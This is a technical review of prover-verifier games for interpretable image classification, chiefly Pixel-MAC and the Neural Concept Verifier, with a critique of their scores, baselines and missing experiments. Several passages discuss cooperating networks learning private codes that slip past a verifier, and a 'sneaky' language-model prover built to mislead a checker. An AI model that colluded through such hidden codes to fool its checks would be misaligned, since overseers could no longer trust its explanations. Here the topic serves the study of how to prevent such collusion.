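An explanation should also mean something to the person who looks at it. Turan and colleagues describe the Pixel-MAC masks they show as broad and diffuse, often covering entire objects or irrelevant background. These include masks from CLEVR-Hans3, where the scores were almost perfect. We can't tell from a mask that covers a metal sphere whether Arthur needed its size, material or colour. The masks are selected examples, and Turan and colleagues didn't test how well people understand them, but the examples illustrate that the game can guarantee informative pixels without making them meaningful to people.

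Enlarging the mask to raise completeness can make the explanation worse. Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained a classifier on pictures with evenly spaced pixels blacked out. With half of the pixels left, its accuracy on ImageNet was 70.7%, compared with 71.2% for whole pictures. Such a mask explains nothing, because it is the same for every picture and leaves all the objects recognizable.

They also report that 20% of the pixels were enough for 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for whole pictures. But they had enlarged all the pictures to 224 × 224, so each original pixel became a block of about 49, and a fifth of the enlarged pixels still includes part of almost every original pixel. We therefore can't infer from this result how accurately Arthur could classify an original 32 × 32 picture from a fifth of its pixels.

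Merlin would have no reason to avoid a mask like this. If half of the pixels, evenly spaced, determine the class, they are a highly informative feature, and Morgana can't use them to mislead Arthur. Completeness, soundness and precision could all be high. A mask has to be small to be useful as an explanation, but the game fails on photographs when masks are small.

### Regions and patches

One solution is to select larger pieces of the picture. Vandenhirtz and Vogt's method, P2P, first divides each picture into about 100 regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A selector then chooses regions, and a classifier sees only those. The method adds regions until the classifier is 80% certain for ImageNet, or 99% for the other datasets, so it selects fewer regions for easy pictures.

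On ImageNet, P2P reached 68.7% accuracy while showing about half of each picture. On the ten everyday categories, it showed 40% of each picture and reached 89.5% accuracy, about the same as a classifier given the whole picture. In those categories, 47% of the selected area lay on the object that defined the class, compared with 25% for a random selection.

P2P has no hostile prover, and its selector and classifier train together, so they could develop a private code. Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested whether the classifier's answers depend on the selected regions, but a code would pass this test because the classifier does use the selection. REAL-X, which is designed to prevent such codes, offers some reassurance. It reached 69.1% on ImageNet in Vandenhirtz and Vogt's comparison, also with half of the picture. A classifier without such a code can evidently do well with half of the picture, but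 that is 25 times the share that Pixel-MAC was allowed.

Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, prevent codes in a different way. Their method reveals a picture one patch at a time:

1. One network, the querier, chooses the first patch without having seen any of the picture.
2. A second network estimates the probability of each class from the patches revealed so far.
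3. The querier looks at the same patches and chooses the next one, aiming for the one that should reduce the uncertainty about the class the most.
4. This continues until the classifier is confident enough or has used up a fixed number of patches.

In one example from CIFAR-10, the first patch shows a snout, and the classifier rates "cat" as more likely than "dog" but doesn't rule out either. Further patches help to distinguish the two, and when an ear appears, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of more than 99%.

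Unlike Merlin, the querier has no information that the classifier lacks, so its choice of patch can't reveal anything new. This removes the main reason for having a Morgana. But the method lacks her test of whether other patches from the same picture would lead to a different answer. It also has no equivalent of the bound on precision, so we have to trust the classifier's estimates of its own certainty.

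For CIFAR-100, the querier chooses from 49 overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Turan and colleagues read from the published curve an accuracy of about 60% after seven patches, four times Pixel-MAC's completeness. They stress that their comparison with this method is not controlled. Seven patches can cover up to 448 pixels, or 44% of the picture, and a single patch has twice as many pixels as Pixel-MAC's entire mask. The result therefore shows that a modest number of patches can carry a lot of information about the class, but not that patches work better than the same number of separate pixels.

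Turan and colleagues also expect patches to become less practical for larger pictures. At the same patch size and spacing, a 224 × 224 picture has 3,025 patches, each showing a much smaller part of an object. Larger patches would reduce that number, but they would show a person less precisely what mattered.

*MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a classifier for chest X-rays, evaluates each patch separately and averages the results, so anyone can see exactly how much each patch contributed. It uses every patch instead of a selection, so there is no prover that could send a code. But it can't use the arrangement of the patches, since shuffling them would leave the average unchanged. It also doesn't give a short list of evidence that is sufficient on its own, which Merlin's selection is meant to provide.

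### The missing runs

Turan and colleagues varied the mask size and the weight on Morgana's loss for their concept version, but they report only one setting per dataset for Pixel-MAC. Long training times may be one reason. On a single graphics processor, Pixel-MAC took about 1.3 days to train on CIFAR-100 and 3 days on ImageNet, while an ordinary network took less than half an hour on CIFAR-100. If these times are for single runs, ten runs with one more mask size would take 13 days on CIFAR-100 and a month on ImageNet. Training time is a less likely reason for COCOLogic, where training took about 4 hours, and for the rendered scenes, where it took less than 2.

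An easy first test would therefore be to reduce the masks on the rendered scenes from 1,500 pixels to 330, or 2% of the picture. This would show whether the small share of the picture shown is enough on its own to make the game fail. Enlarging the masks on the photographs would show how much of the picture Arthur needs, and at what point the masks stop explaining anything.

A run without Morgana would help separate the effect of small masks from that of poor training. If Merlin and Arthur did well on CIFAR-100 without her, as they did on MNIST by using a code, we would know that the networks can learn to communicate through 32 pixels and that Morgana's presence lowers completeness. If completeness stayed near 15%, the problem would be the training itself.

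Part of the gap may also come from Arthur's smaller network. Pixel-MAC's Arthur was a ResNet-18, while the ordinary network in the comparison was a ResNet-50. Turan and colleagues don't report how well a ResNet-18 classifies the same photographs when given each one in full.

The most useful experiment still to be run is probably a full game with patches. The 49 patches on CIFAR-100 allow only 18,424 choices of three. Morgana could try all of them on all 10,000 test pictures with about 184 million evaluations of Arthur, which is feasible on current hardware. Her search would then be perfect, so α would no longer be a hidden weakness of the guarantee. κ would still be unknown, but its proven upper limit would fall from a number with 61 digits to 18,424.

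## Does playing over concepts instead of pixels solve the problem?

After the poor results on photographs, Turan and colleagues changed what the provers select. Their Neural Concept Verifier (NCV), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, plays the game over concepts such as "handlebars" or "small metal sphere". A program called the concept extractor first turns the picture into a *concept encoding*, a list of numbers that each measure how strongly one concept is present. Merlin and Morgana each select a few entries from this list, and Arthur sees only those entries before he names a class or abstains.

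Concept encodings were already common in *concept bottleneck models* (CBMs), which compute an encoding and then predict the class from it alone. Most CBMs predict with a linear layer, which multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds the results. In NCV, Arthur is a neural network, which can also use rules that a weighted sum can't express. The encoding can be long because the game limits how many entries Arthur sees per picture.

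The extractor is fixed before the game begins, and the three players can't change it. If they could, Merlin and Arthur might gradually turn "handlebars" into a code word for something else, and the phrase the user reads would no longer describe what the number measures.

### Two sources of concepts

For the rendered scenes, the extractor is Neural Concept Binder (NCB), which Stammer and colleagues introduced in *Neural Concept Binder* (2024). It learns from unlabelled pictures. A "soft binding" step separates the objects in a picture and describes each one by several factors, such as its shape or colour. A "hard binding" step then compares each description with clusters of similar descriptions from earlier pictures and replaces it with the symbol for the best match. Two scenes with a metal sphere can therefore get the same symbol for the sphere's material. NCB doesn't supply the word "metal",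 so a person has to work out what the examples in the cluster have in common. In the NCV experiments, the encoding has 64 entries, and each prover selects 12.

For the photographs, the extractor uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures from the internet. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, the other does the same for a phrase, and the two embeddings are similar if the phrase fits the picture. Turan and colleagues took the 10,000 most common one- and two-word phrases from LAION, a large collection of captioned web pictures, and calculated how similar each phrase's embedding is to the picture's. These 10,000 similarities are the concept encoding, and each prover selects 32 of them.

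An earlier method, SpLiCE, describes pictures with the same kind of vocabulary, but it solves an optimization problem for each picture to find a short list of phrases. NCV keeps all the similarities and lets the provers choose the phrases.

### One picture of a biker

A 2025 poster by Turan and colleagues illustrates the system with a picture of a biker. Merlin selects "handlebars", "person" and "engine", and Arthur answers "Biker". The table adds invented similarities, an invented selection by Morgana and a second class, "cyclist". In this example, each prover selects three phrases instead of 32.

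| Phrase | Similarity to the picture | Merlin shows it | Morgana shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| handlebars | 0.27 | Yes | Yes |
| person | 0.22 | Yes | Yes |
| engine | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| wheels | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| kitchen | 0.11 | No | No |

Arthur has already learned to classify complete encodings by the time the game starts. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The provers' networks read the complete encoding and give every phrase a score. The scores form a soft mask, which means that Arthur sees each similarity multiplied by its score.
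2. Merlin adjusts his network to lower his loss, and Morgana adjusts hers to raise her loss. Arthur's network stays fixed during this step.
3. For each prover, the three scores furthest from zero become 1 and all the others become 0. This is the hard mask.
4. Arthur adjusts his network to lower his own loss on the two hard selections.

Merlin's loss is the same as on MNIST, −log p(y), where p(y) is Arthur's probability for the correct class. If the correct class is "biker" and Merlin's three phrases lead Arthur to give it a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.32 bits.

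Morgana leaves out the engine, since a person with handlebars and wheels could just as well be a cyclist. Suppose Arthur now gives 0.2 to "biker", 0.3 to "cyclist" and 0.5 to "don't know". Turan and colleagues define the loss for Morgana's selection with a target that can switch. The target is the correct class if Arthur considers it at least as likely as "don't know", and otherwise the target is "don't know". The loss is

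−log p(target) − log(1 + e^(−|z(y) − z(⊥)|)),

where ⊥ stands for "don't know", and z(y) and z(⊥) are the raw scores from which Arthur's network calculates the two probabilities. The exponential is simply the smaller of these probabilities divided by the larger, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The target is "don't know", so the loss is −log 0.5 − log 1.4, or 1.00 − 0.49 = 0.51 bits.

The second term exactly cancels the effect of the switch, although Turan and colleagues describe it as a penalty on the gap between the two scores. Multiplying the larger probability by 1 plus the ratio of the smaller to the larger gives their sum, so the loss always equals −log(p(y) + p(⊥)). In the example, this is −log 0.7, again 0.51 bits. NCV therefore uses the same loss as the MNIST experiments, in a different notation.

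Arthur's loss is again the γ-weighted sum of the two. It is 0.42 bits with γ = 0.5, the value used in the runs on rendered scenes.

As in Pixel-MAC, the provers still train on soft masks that Arthur never learns from. The published description allows the scores to be any real number, so a prover could double a similarity or make it negative during training, although a hard mask can only show or hide it. Turan and colleagues leave training directly on hard masks to future work.

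Concepts also let Merlin prove that something is absent. In a picture of a cyclist, he can show Arthur a low similarity for "engine". Morgana can hide the engine of a motorcycle, but she can't lower its similarity. With pixels, Merlin would have to show every place where an engine could be.

After training, Morgana is no longer needed. The extractor encodes a new picture, Merlin selects phrases, and Arthur answers. Merlin's network doesn't take the correct class as input, so it can handle unlabelled pictures, unlike the search-based Merlin on MNIST.

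### Scores and training times

The scores below are percentages. The numbers of runs and the ordinary networks are the same as in the comparison with Pixel-MAC.

| Dataset | Completeness | Soundness | Ordinary network | NCV training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 98.92 | 100.00 | 97.87 | About 1.5 minutes |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.89 | 100.00 | 98.71 | About 5 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.32 | 99.99 | 81.45 | About 20 minutes |
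| ImageNet-1k | 67.04 | 99.94 | 76.01 | About 5 hours |
| COCOLogic | 75.42 | 97.87 | 65.80 | About 5 minutes |

NCV's completeness is more than five times Pixel-MAC's on CIFAR-100 and almost twice as high on ImageNet. NCV also beats the ordinary network on three of the five datasets. Its 75.42% on COCOLogic is a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Turan and colleagues don't state whether the ResNet-50's 65.80% is also a balanced accuracy, so NCV's lead of almost 10 points may partly reflect a different measure.

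On ImageNet, whether NCV beats an ordinary network depends on the network. The 2025 poster compared NCV with a ResNet-18, which reached 66.16%, slightly less than NCV. The 2026 paper uses the stronger ResNet-50, and NCV is 9 points behind it. The poster also reports that the ResNet-18 reached 79.73% on whole CIFAR-100 pictures. That is less than 2 points below the ResNet-50, so Pixel-MAC's smaller network explains very little of its failure on CIFAR-100.

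NCV trains about 90 times faster than Pixel-MAC on CIFAR-100 and about 14 times faster on ImageNet. The paper claims a speed-up of "1–3 orders of magnitude", but its reported times support a factor of about 100 at most. These times include Arthur's initial training on complete encodings. They exclude the training of CLIP and, apparently, the one-time calculation of the encodings.

The almost perfect soundness scores are suspicious because Morgana could always copy Merlin. If Merlin's selection from a picture of an oak leads Arthur to answer "maple", Morgana could send the same selection and succeed. A capable Morgana should therefore succeed at least as often as Merlin accidentally misleads Arthur. On CIFAR-100, Arthur fails to name the correct class for 16.7% of Merlin's selections, but Morgana gets him to name a wrong class for only about 0.01% of pictures.

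Two explanations could reconcile these numbers. Arthur may abstain on practically every picture where Merlin fails, although nothing in Merlin's loss rewards abstention. Or Morgana may be missing selections that Merlin finds, in which case the true soundness could be much lower. Counting how often Arthur gives Merlin a wrong answer rather than "don't know" would show which is the case, but Turan and colleagues don't report this count.

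### Was it the concepts or CLIP?

Turan and colleagues list "scalability through dimensionality reduction" as an advantage of concepts. This fits the rendered scenes, where there are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 of 64 entries, while the number of pixel masks has some 2,180 digits. It also fits ImageNet and COCOLogic, but it can't explain CIFAR-100, where the improvement was greatest. A CIFAR-100 picture has only 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 numbers counting red, green and blue separately, so the 10,000 concepts are a longer description than the picture itself. There are about 4 × 10⁹² ways to choose 32 of the concepts, roughly 10³² times as many as for 32 pixels.

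A better explanation is that each concept is informative on its own. A single blue pixel could come from almost any class, while a high similarity to "rodeo" rules out most of them. CLIP also calculates every similarity from the entire picture, so after Merlin hides 9,968 phrases, each of the 32 remaining similarities still depends on the whole image.

Most of the hard work of recognition has therefore happened before the game starts. Arthur reached 85.96% on CIFAR-100 when he saw all 10,000 similarities and there were no provers. CLIP had learned from a huge number of captioned pictures, while Pixel-MAC's networks had nothing comparable to draw on. NCV changed two things at once, the kind of feature and the pretraining behind it, and no reported run separates them:

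| CIFAR-100 completeness | Provers select pixels or patches | Provers select concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Without CLIP | 15% (Pixel-MAC) | Not reported |
| With CLIP | Not reported | 83% (NCV) |

One could fill the bottom left cell by giving Arthur a CLIP image network and letting the provers select patches of the picture. The hidden patches would have to be removed before the network processes the picture, since otherwise the features of the visible patches would contain information about their hidden neighbours. The provers would also need CLIP features, so that they had the same information about the picture as NCV's provers. If this version reached, say, 75%, most of the improvement would be due to CLIP, whereas if it stayed near 15%, the improvement would be due to the concepts.

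The top right cell needs an extractor that learned its concepts without CLIP. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2026) point out that modern CBMs depend on CLIP and that the alternatives usually require people to annotate concepts. They propose a CBM that needs neither, and it might serve as a starting point.

Another of the paper's comparisons comes close to this cell. Turan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to predict the CLIP similarities, then used a method called Deep Concept Reasoning to learn logical rules from its predictions. The combined system reached 51.76% accuracy on CIFAR-100. They present this as evidence that NCV can beat other interpretable nonlinear classifiers, but NCV gets the similarities directly from CLIP, while the ResNet-18 had to learn to imitate them. The combined system also has a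 different classifier and no game, so we can't tell from the result how much accuracy was lost by not using CLIP.

The results on rendered scenes don't settle the question either. NCB doesn't use CLIP, but it was pretrained on very similar scenes. Since Pixel-MAC was already close to perfect on the rendered scenes, concepts could add only 2.3 points on CLEVR-Hans3 and 0.3 on CLEVR-Hans7.

A simpler experiment would test whether the phrases matter. A CLIP embedding is usually several hundred numbers, and each similarity is a weighted sum of them. One could replace the 10,000 phrases with 10,000 random sets of weights and train NCV as before. If completeness stayed around 83%, the accuracy would come from CLIP's embedding rather than the meaning of the phrases. One could also show Arthur the same 32 phrases for every picture. If he did nearly as well, Merlin's choice would explain as little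 as a mask of evenly spaced pixels. At 20 minutes a run, ten runs of either experiment on CIFAR-100 would take less than four hours.

### Shortcuts in the rendered scenes

A classifier learns a *shortcut* when it relies on something that happens to accompany a class in the training data, like the source tag on the horse pictures. The original versions of CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7 contain such shortcuts on purpose. For example, grey cubes indicate one particular class in the training and validation pictures but not in the test pictures. The main results above come from versions without shortcuts.

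Turan and colleagues trained NCV and two CBMs on the versions with shortcuts, replacing different shares of the pictures with clean ones. All three models used NCB encodings. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on test pictures without the shortcut.

| Clean pictures | Linear CBM, CLEVR-Hans3 | Nonlinear CBM, CLEVR-Hans3 | NCV, CLEVR-Hans3 | Linear CBM, CLEVR-Hans7 | Nonlinear CBM, CLEVR-Hans7 | NCV, CLEVR-Hans7 |
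|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.54 | 95.04 | 94.21 | 85.27 | 90.69 | 92.23 |
| 1% (105) | 91.03 | 94.84 | 97.11 | 85.41 | 92.65 | 94.68 |
| 5% (525) | 93.34 | 96.13 | 98.88 | 86.37 | 95.19 | 96.24 |
| 20% (2,100) | 93.46 | 98.09 | 98.82 | 87.21 | 97.00 | 97.74 |

NCV has the highest test accuracy in seven of the eight settings, not in "every setting" as the paper states. The exception is CLEVR-Hans3 without any clean pictures, where the nonlinear CBM scores 95.04% and NCV scores 94.21%. If each figure is an average of 20 runs, this difference is about twice its standard error, so it may not be due to chance. In this setting, NCV also lost the most accuracy of the three models when the shortcut disappeared, 5.23 percentage points compared with 3.66 for the nonlinear CBM.

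Without clean pictures, the game can't remove the shortcut, because Morgana never finds a grey cube in the other classes. With a few clean pictures it can, and Morgana may make better use of them than ordinary training does. Suppose one of the 105 clean pictures shows a grey cube but belongs to another class. An ordinary classifier also sees the other objects, so it can classify the picture correctly and still rely on grey cubes elsewhere. Morgana can show Arthur only the grey cube. If this misleads him, his loss is large, and training pushes him strongly to stop relying on grey cubes. This would explain why the advantage on CLEVR-Hans3 appears with only 1% of clean pictures, but nobody has tested the explanation.

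Longer training could also explain NCV's advantage. In the main experiments, the nonlinear CBM has exactly the same accuracy as Arthur had before the game, so they appear to be the same network. NCV starts from that network and trains it for another 50 passes through the data. If the shortcut experiments used the same procedure, NCV had more opportunity to learn from the clean pictures. Training the nonlinear CBM for 50 more passes would show how much of the advantage remains. Training Merlin and Arthur without Morgana would show how much of it is due to her.

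No comparable experiments use photographs. CLIP may have learned shortcuts of its own from web pictures, and Turan and colleagues acknowledge that NCV inherits CLIP's biases to some extent. Since the extractor is frozen, the game can stop Arthur from using a biased concept but can't correct the concept itself.

### What a user gets to read

On CLEVR-Hans3, the explanation in the published example matches the rule that defines the class, which is a small cube and a small metal sphere. NCB's concepts have no names, so the explanation consists of small pictures of single objects, reconstructed from the entries that Merlin selected. These are much clearer than scattered pixels. But any picture of a sphere also has a colour, so to find out whether the colour mattered, one still has to check which entries Merlin selected.

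On ImageNet, the explanations are lists of phrases. Turan and colleagues report the five phrases that Merlin selected most often across 32 test pictures of each of six classes:

| Class | Merlin's most frequent phrases |
|---|---|
| Cowboy hat | fedora, cowgirl, rodeo, southwestern, boots |
| Crate | shipment, logistics, crate, wood, cardboard |
| Paper towel | tissue, napkin, papers, wipe, toilet |
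| Candle | candle, candles, advent, yen, cover |
| Slot machine | slots, bet, customizable, odds, bingo |
| Web site | homepage, websites, screenshot, browse, invite |

Most of these phrases are obviously related to the class, and a linear CBM with the same vocabulary uses similar ones. A few, such as "yen" for a candle and "customizable" for a slot machine, are hard to interpret. Turan and colleagues chose the six classes because both methods select clearly meaningful concepts for them, and they warn that the quality of the concepts varies across the other 994.

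Turan and colleagues left class names in the vocabulary, so Merlin can show Arthur that a picture has a high similarity to "candle". CLIP can classify pictures by itself by comparing them with the name of every class and picking the most similar, so Merlin is then largely passing on CLIP's own classification. The user learns that the picture shows a candle because it looks like a candle, but not which parts of the picture led CLIP to this conclusion. Turan and colleagues argue correctly that Arthur isn't handed the answer, because he receives only similarities and Merlin still has to choose a useful subset, but this doesn't make the explanation any better.

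An easy test would be to remove all class names and their close synonyms from the vocabulary. Merlin would then have to support "candle" with phrases like "wax" or "flame", if the vocabulary contains them. If completeness fell sharply, that would mean NCV had relied more on CLIP's answer than on evidence for it.

The lists also show only the top five phrases, so they omit at least 27 of the 32 that Arthur gets for each picture. Each list covers 32 pictures, so it describes the class more than any single decision. "Fedora" and "rodeo" are selected for about 30 of the 32 pictures of cowboy hats, but the other phrases vary from picture to picture.

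More importantly, the user sees only the phrases, while Arthur sees how similar each one is to the picture. If Merlin shows him "fedora", a high similarity would suggest some kind of hat, while a moderate one might help him tell a cowboy hat from an actual fedora. Arthur can also combine the 32 similarities in ways that a list of phrases doesn't reveal. At a minimum, the user should see each phrase's similarity to the picture and its typical similarity to other pictures.

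Turan and colleagues didn't test the concept explanations on people either, so the claim that concepts are easier to understand than pixels rests on examples, though it is very plausible for those examples. A user study could follow Chang and colleagues' study of beer reviews and ask people to guess the class from Merlin's 32 phrases and, separately, from Morgana's. It should also test whether people use the phrases the same way the extractor does. Debole and colleagues (2025), cited by Turan and colleagues, found that concepts from pretrained models can differ from what experts mean by the same words, even when the classifier is accurate.

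### No replication so far

No independent group appears to have repeated the NCV experiments or published a direct follow-up. Prover-verifier games for language models have had some follow-up. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained language models to write solutions that a verifier model can check, with a helpful and a "sneaky" prover. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reproduces this training with different models and several changes, such as giving the sneaky prover the correct answer. Some of the changes are meant to speed up training.

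The reproduction confirmed Kirchner and colleagues' finding that the helpful prover becomes less accurate after a certain amount of training. In the fourth round, the sneaky prover failed for eight epochs to reach the score that the verifier gave the helpful prover, and the researchers stopped the training. The same failure in NCV would look like excellent soundness, so a replication should train a new Morgana against the finished Arthur, starting from a copy of Merlin's selections.

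## How much accuracy does the game cost, and what does a nonlinear verifier add?

Most concept models predict with a linear layer rather than a neural network like Arthur, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) lists only a few exceptions. A linear layer is easy to read, but it can't express some simple rules.

### Rules that no weighted sum can express

Turan and colleagues demonstrate this with synthetic pictures of one to four shapes, each a square or a circle and either orange or blue. In the XOR task, a picture belongs to class one if it contains an orange square or a blue circle. In the counting task, it belongs to class one if exactly one shape is blue. The classifiers receive a perfect description of every shape, so errors can only come from the final step.

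| Task | Linear layer | Neural network with 16 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 76.6% | 95.3% |
| Exactly one blue shape | 67.7% | 98.2% |

Pictures with a single shape show why the linear layer can't compute XOR. Suppose the layer adds a for orange, b for a square and a constant c for every picture, and outputs "class one" if the total is above zero. An orange square then scores a + b + c and a blue circle scores c, which sum to a + b + 2c. An orange circle scores a + c and a blue square scores b + c, which have the same sum. So no choice of weights can put both scores in the first pair above zero and both in the second pair below it.

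Counting fails for a similar reason. Two orange shapes should score below zero, and turning either one blue should raise the score above zero. But turning both blue raises it even higher, although the picture now has one blue shape too many.

The 76.6% on XOR probably isn't a partial success. If every number of shapes and every combination of shape and colour is equally likely, 49 out of 64 pictures (76.6%) contain an orange square or a blue circle, so a layer that always answered "class one" would do just as well.

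Turan and colleagues also mention an illness that requires three out of five symptoms. If "three" means "at least three", this rule doesn't need a neural network, because a linear layer can apply it by giving each symptom a weight of 1 and setting the threshold at 2.5.

One could also keep the linear layer and choose better concepts. If "exactly one blue shape" is itself a concept, the counting task becomes trivial. Turan and colleagues accept that suitable concepts make any task linear, but they object that such concepts are harder to detect and understand, and that each new task needs new ones. Changing the concepts also moves the nonlinear step into the concept extractor, where the user sees even less of it.

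### What the game costs

The table compares linear and nonlinear CBMs with NCV. It also gives Arthur's accuracy before the game, when he sees all the concepts and there are no provers. The last column gives the difference between this accuracy and NCV's completeness in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Linear CBM | Nonlinear CBM | Arthur before the game | NCV | Cost of the game |
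|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 95.44 | 98.13 | 98.13 | 98.92 | None |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 89.12 | 97.83 | 97.83 | 97.89 | None |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.42 | 79.29 | 85.96 | 83.32 | 2.6 |
| COCOLogic | 58.84 | 70.09 | 81.39 | 75.42 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-1k | 68.59 | 69.02 | 77.07 | 67.04 | 10.0 |

Replacing the linear layer with a neural network helps most where the classes are logical rules. It adds 8.7 points on CLEVR-Hans7 and 11.3 on COCOLogic, but only 0.4 on ImageNet. The small gain on ImageNet makes sense, because "wax" is evidence for a candle almost regardless of what else is in the picture. In CLEVR-Hans, by contrast, the properties have to belong to the same object. As in the XOR problem, a linear layer that adds up properties can't distinguish a metal sphere next to a rubber cube from a rubber sphere next to a metal cube.

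On ImageNet, the largest dataset, NCV is less accurate than both CBMs, including the linear one. Turan and colleagues attribute this to the small benefit of a nonlinear classifier there and the difficulty of training three players. A user who cares only about the accuracy of a concept-based classifier would therefore do better on ImageNet with the linear CBM, the simplest model in the table, than with NCV.

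NCV is more accurate than the nonlinear CBM on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic because it uses a richer encoding. The CBMs use SpLiCE's short lists of phrases, while NCV starts from all 10,000 CLIP similarities. With these, Arthur was already 7 to 11 points more accurate than the nonlinear CBM before the game began, and the game reduced that lead.

The fair comparison is between NCV and Arthur before the game, since both start from the same encoding. In this comparison, the game lowers accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100, about 6 on COCOLogic and 10 on ImageNet. The COCOLogic figure is the least certain, because NCV's score there is a balanced accuracy and Turan and colleagues don't state whether Arthur's earlier score is one too. Accuracy doesn't fall on the rendered scenes, and the small gain on CLEVR-Hans3 may simply come from training Arthur for longer.

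### The missing linear baseline

Nobody has reported the accuracy of a linear layer given all 10,000 similarities. That result would show how much of Arthur's accuracy before the game comes from the richer encoding and how much from his nonlinear network. The linear layer would probably do well, but its weights would explain very little.

The reason is that each similarity is a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's embedding of the picture. If f is the embedding, W₁ turns it into similarities and W₂ turns those into class scores, then

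W₂(W₁f) = (W₂W₁)f.

The two steps are equivalent to a single linear layer on the embedding, so the phrases hardly matter as long as there are enough different ones to preserve its information.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. Their linear concept models reached more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. After they added a nonlinear step between the image embedding and the concepts, replacing the relevant concepts with random words reduced accuracy by roughly 25 points. Wolfgang Stammer is an author of both this paper and the NCV paper.

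Arthur has the same weakness before the game. The network is nonlinear, but its first layer is linear, so that layer can be merged with the similarity computation in the same way. Arthur's 77% on ImageNet is therefore best understood as the accuracy of a neural network applied to CLIP's embedding, with the phrases as only an intermediate linear step. That figure is the right baseline for measuring how much accuracy the game loses, but Arthur before the game isn't an interpretable alternative to NCV.

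SpLiCE avoids the collapse because its short lists are not a linear function of the embedding. Merlin avoids it too, because he hides different phrases for different pictures. So some of the 10-point accuracy loss on ImageNet comes from a real restriction on what Arthur can use.

Ten points is also not much compared with the effect of changing the image network. Tapli and colleagues' own concept model has a linear final layer, but with a network called Perception Encoder it reaches 81.6% on ImageNet and 92.5% on CIFAR-100. We can't compare these results directly with NCV's because the image networks differ. But on the 100-class version of ImageNet, switching from a ResNet to Perception Encoder raised their model's accuracy from 89.2% to 95.8% with the same source of concepts.

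### Is the price for short explanations or for soundness?

Turan and colleagues separately varied the number of concepts that Arthur sees and the pressure from Morgana. The next table gives completeness, in percent, for different mask sizes. The values for 32 concepts are the main results, and the others come from validation images.

| Concepts shown | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.32 | 55.96 |
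| 8 | 71.20 | 60.98 |
| 16 | 81.82 | 64.60 |
| 32 | 83.32 | 67.04 |
| 64 | 84.01 | 69.03 |
| All 10,000, before the game | 85.96 | 77.07 |

On ImageNet, each doubling of the mask size improves accuracy by less than the one before. Even with 64 concepts, which few people would read through, Arthur is 8 points less accurate than with the full encoding. With four concepts, he picks the right one of 1,000 classes more than half the time, but his accuracy is 11 points lower than with the usual 32 and 21 points lower than without the game.

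Shortening the explanations reduces completeness much less on the rendered scenes. Using 4 of the 64 entries instead of 12 lowers completeness from 98.9% to 97.7% on CLEVR-Hans3 and from 97.9% to 96.7% on CLEVR-Hans7.

The CIFAR-100 result for eight concepts has a standard deviation of 22 points across ten runs, which a single failed run could explain. If nine runs reached about 78% and one reached about 7%, the average and spread would roughly match those reported, and 78% would fall between the results for 4 and 16 concepts. Completeness on the training pictures varied by less than 3 points, so whatever went wrong affected only new pictures. Anyone who trains NCV should run it several times and check each run on pictures it hasn't seen.

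To test the effect of Morgana, Turan and colleagues varied her weight γ in Arthur's loss between 0 and 0.5, with three runs for each value. Completeness hardly changed on any of the three photograph datasets, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100, 10.4% on ImageNet and 51.8% on COCOLogic at γ = 0, where Arthur ignores Morgana's selections during training. With even a small weight on Morgana's loss, soundness was close to its values in the main results.

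Training for soundness therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little, at least against this Morgana and for γ up to 0.5. The MNIST experiments used γ = 0.75, which the sweep doesn't cover. At γ = 0, Morgana's loss is absent and nothing in training rewards Arthur for answering "don't know", so he will name some class for almost any selection, however uninformative. This also lowers soundness, so the low score at γ = 0 isn't purely a sign of private codes.

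The run without Morgana suggests that showing only 32 concepts doesn't fully explain the 10-point loss on ImageNet. Merlin reads the complete encoding, and his network is much like Arthur's, so he should be able to recognise the class about as well as Arthur did before the game. Without Morgana to stop them, Merlin and Arthur could also use a private code, as they did on MNIST, and completeness could approach 77%. It stayed about the same, so the players apparently failed to learn such a code, and at least part of the loss comes from the training rather than from how much 32 phrases can convey.

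Results on the rendered scenes of CLEVR-Hans7 support this. With four entries, Turan and colleagues measured a completeness of 96.7% when the provers were Set Transformers, which can handle objects listed in any order, and 92.7% when they were simpler networks. Arthur's network type and the number of entries he received were the same, so the 4-point difference came from how well the provers learned to select entries. Better training might reduce the accuracy loss on ImageNet too.

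### Nonlinear rules that people can read

A nonlinear classifier doesn't have to be a neural network. Deep Concept Reasoning (DCR), which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, uses neural networks only to write a logical rule for each picture. Their example is a banana, defined as "yellow and not round":

1. One network decides whether each concept should be present or absent. Here "yellow" should be present and "round" absent.
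2. Another network decides which concepts matter. It drops "soft", since bananas can be soft or hard.
3. The model applies the rule to truth values between 0 and 1. If "yellow" is 0.9 true and "round" is 0.2 true, then "not round" is 0.8 true. The whole rule is as true as its weakest part, which is 0.8.

DCR can express XOR because it can give different pictures different rules, such as "orange and square" for one and "not orange and not square" for another. Joining the rules from all the training pictures with "or" gives one formula for the class.

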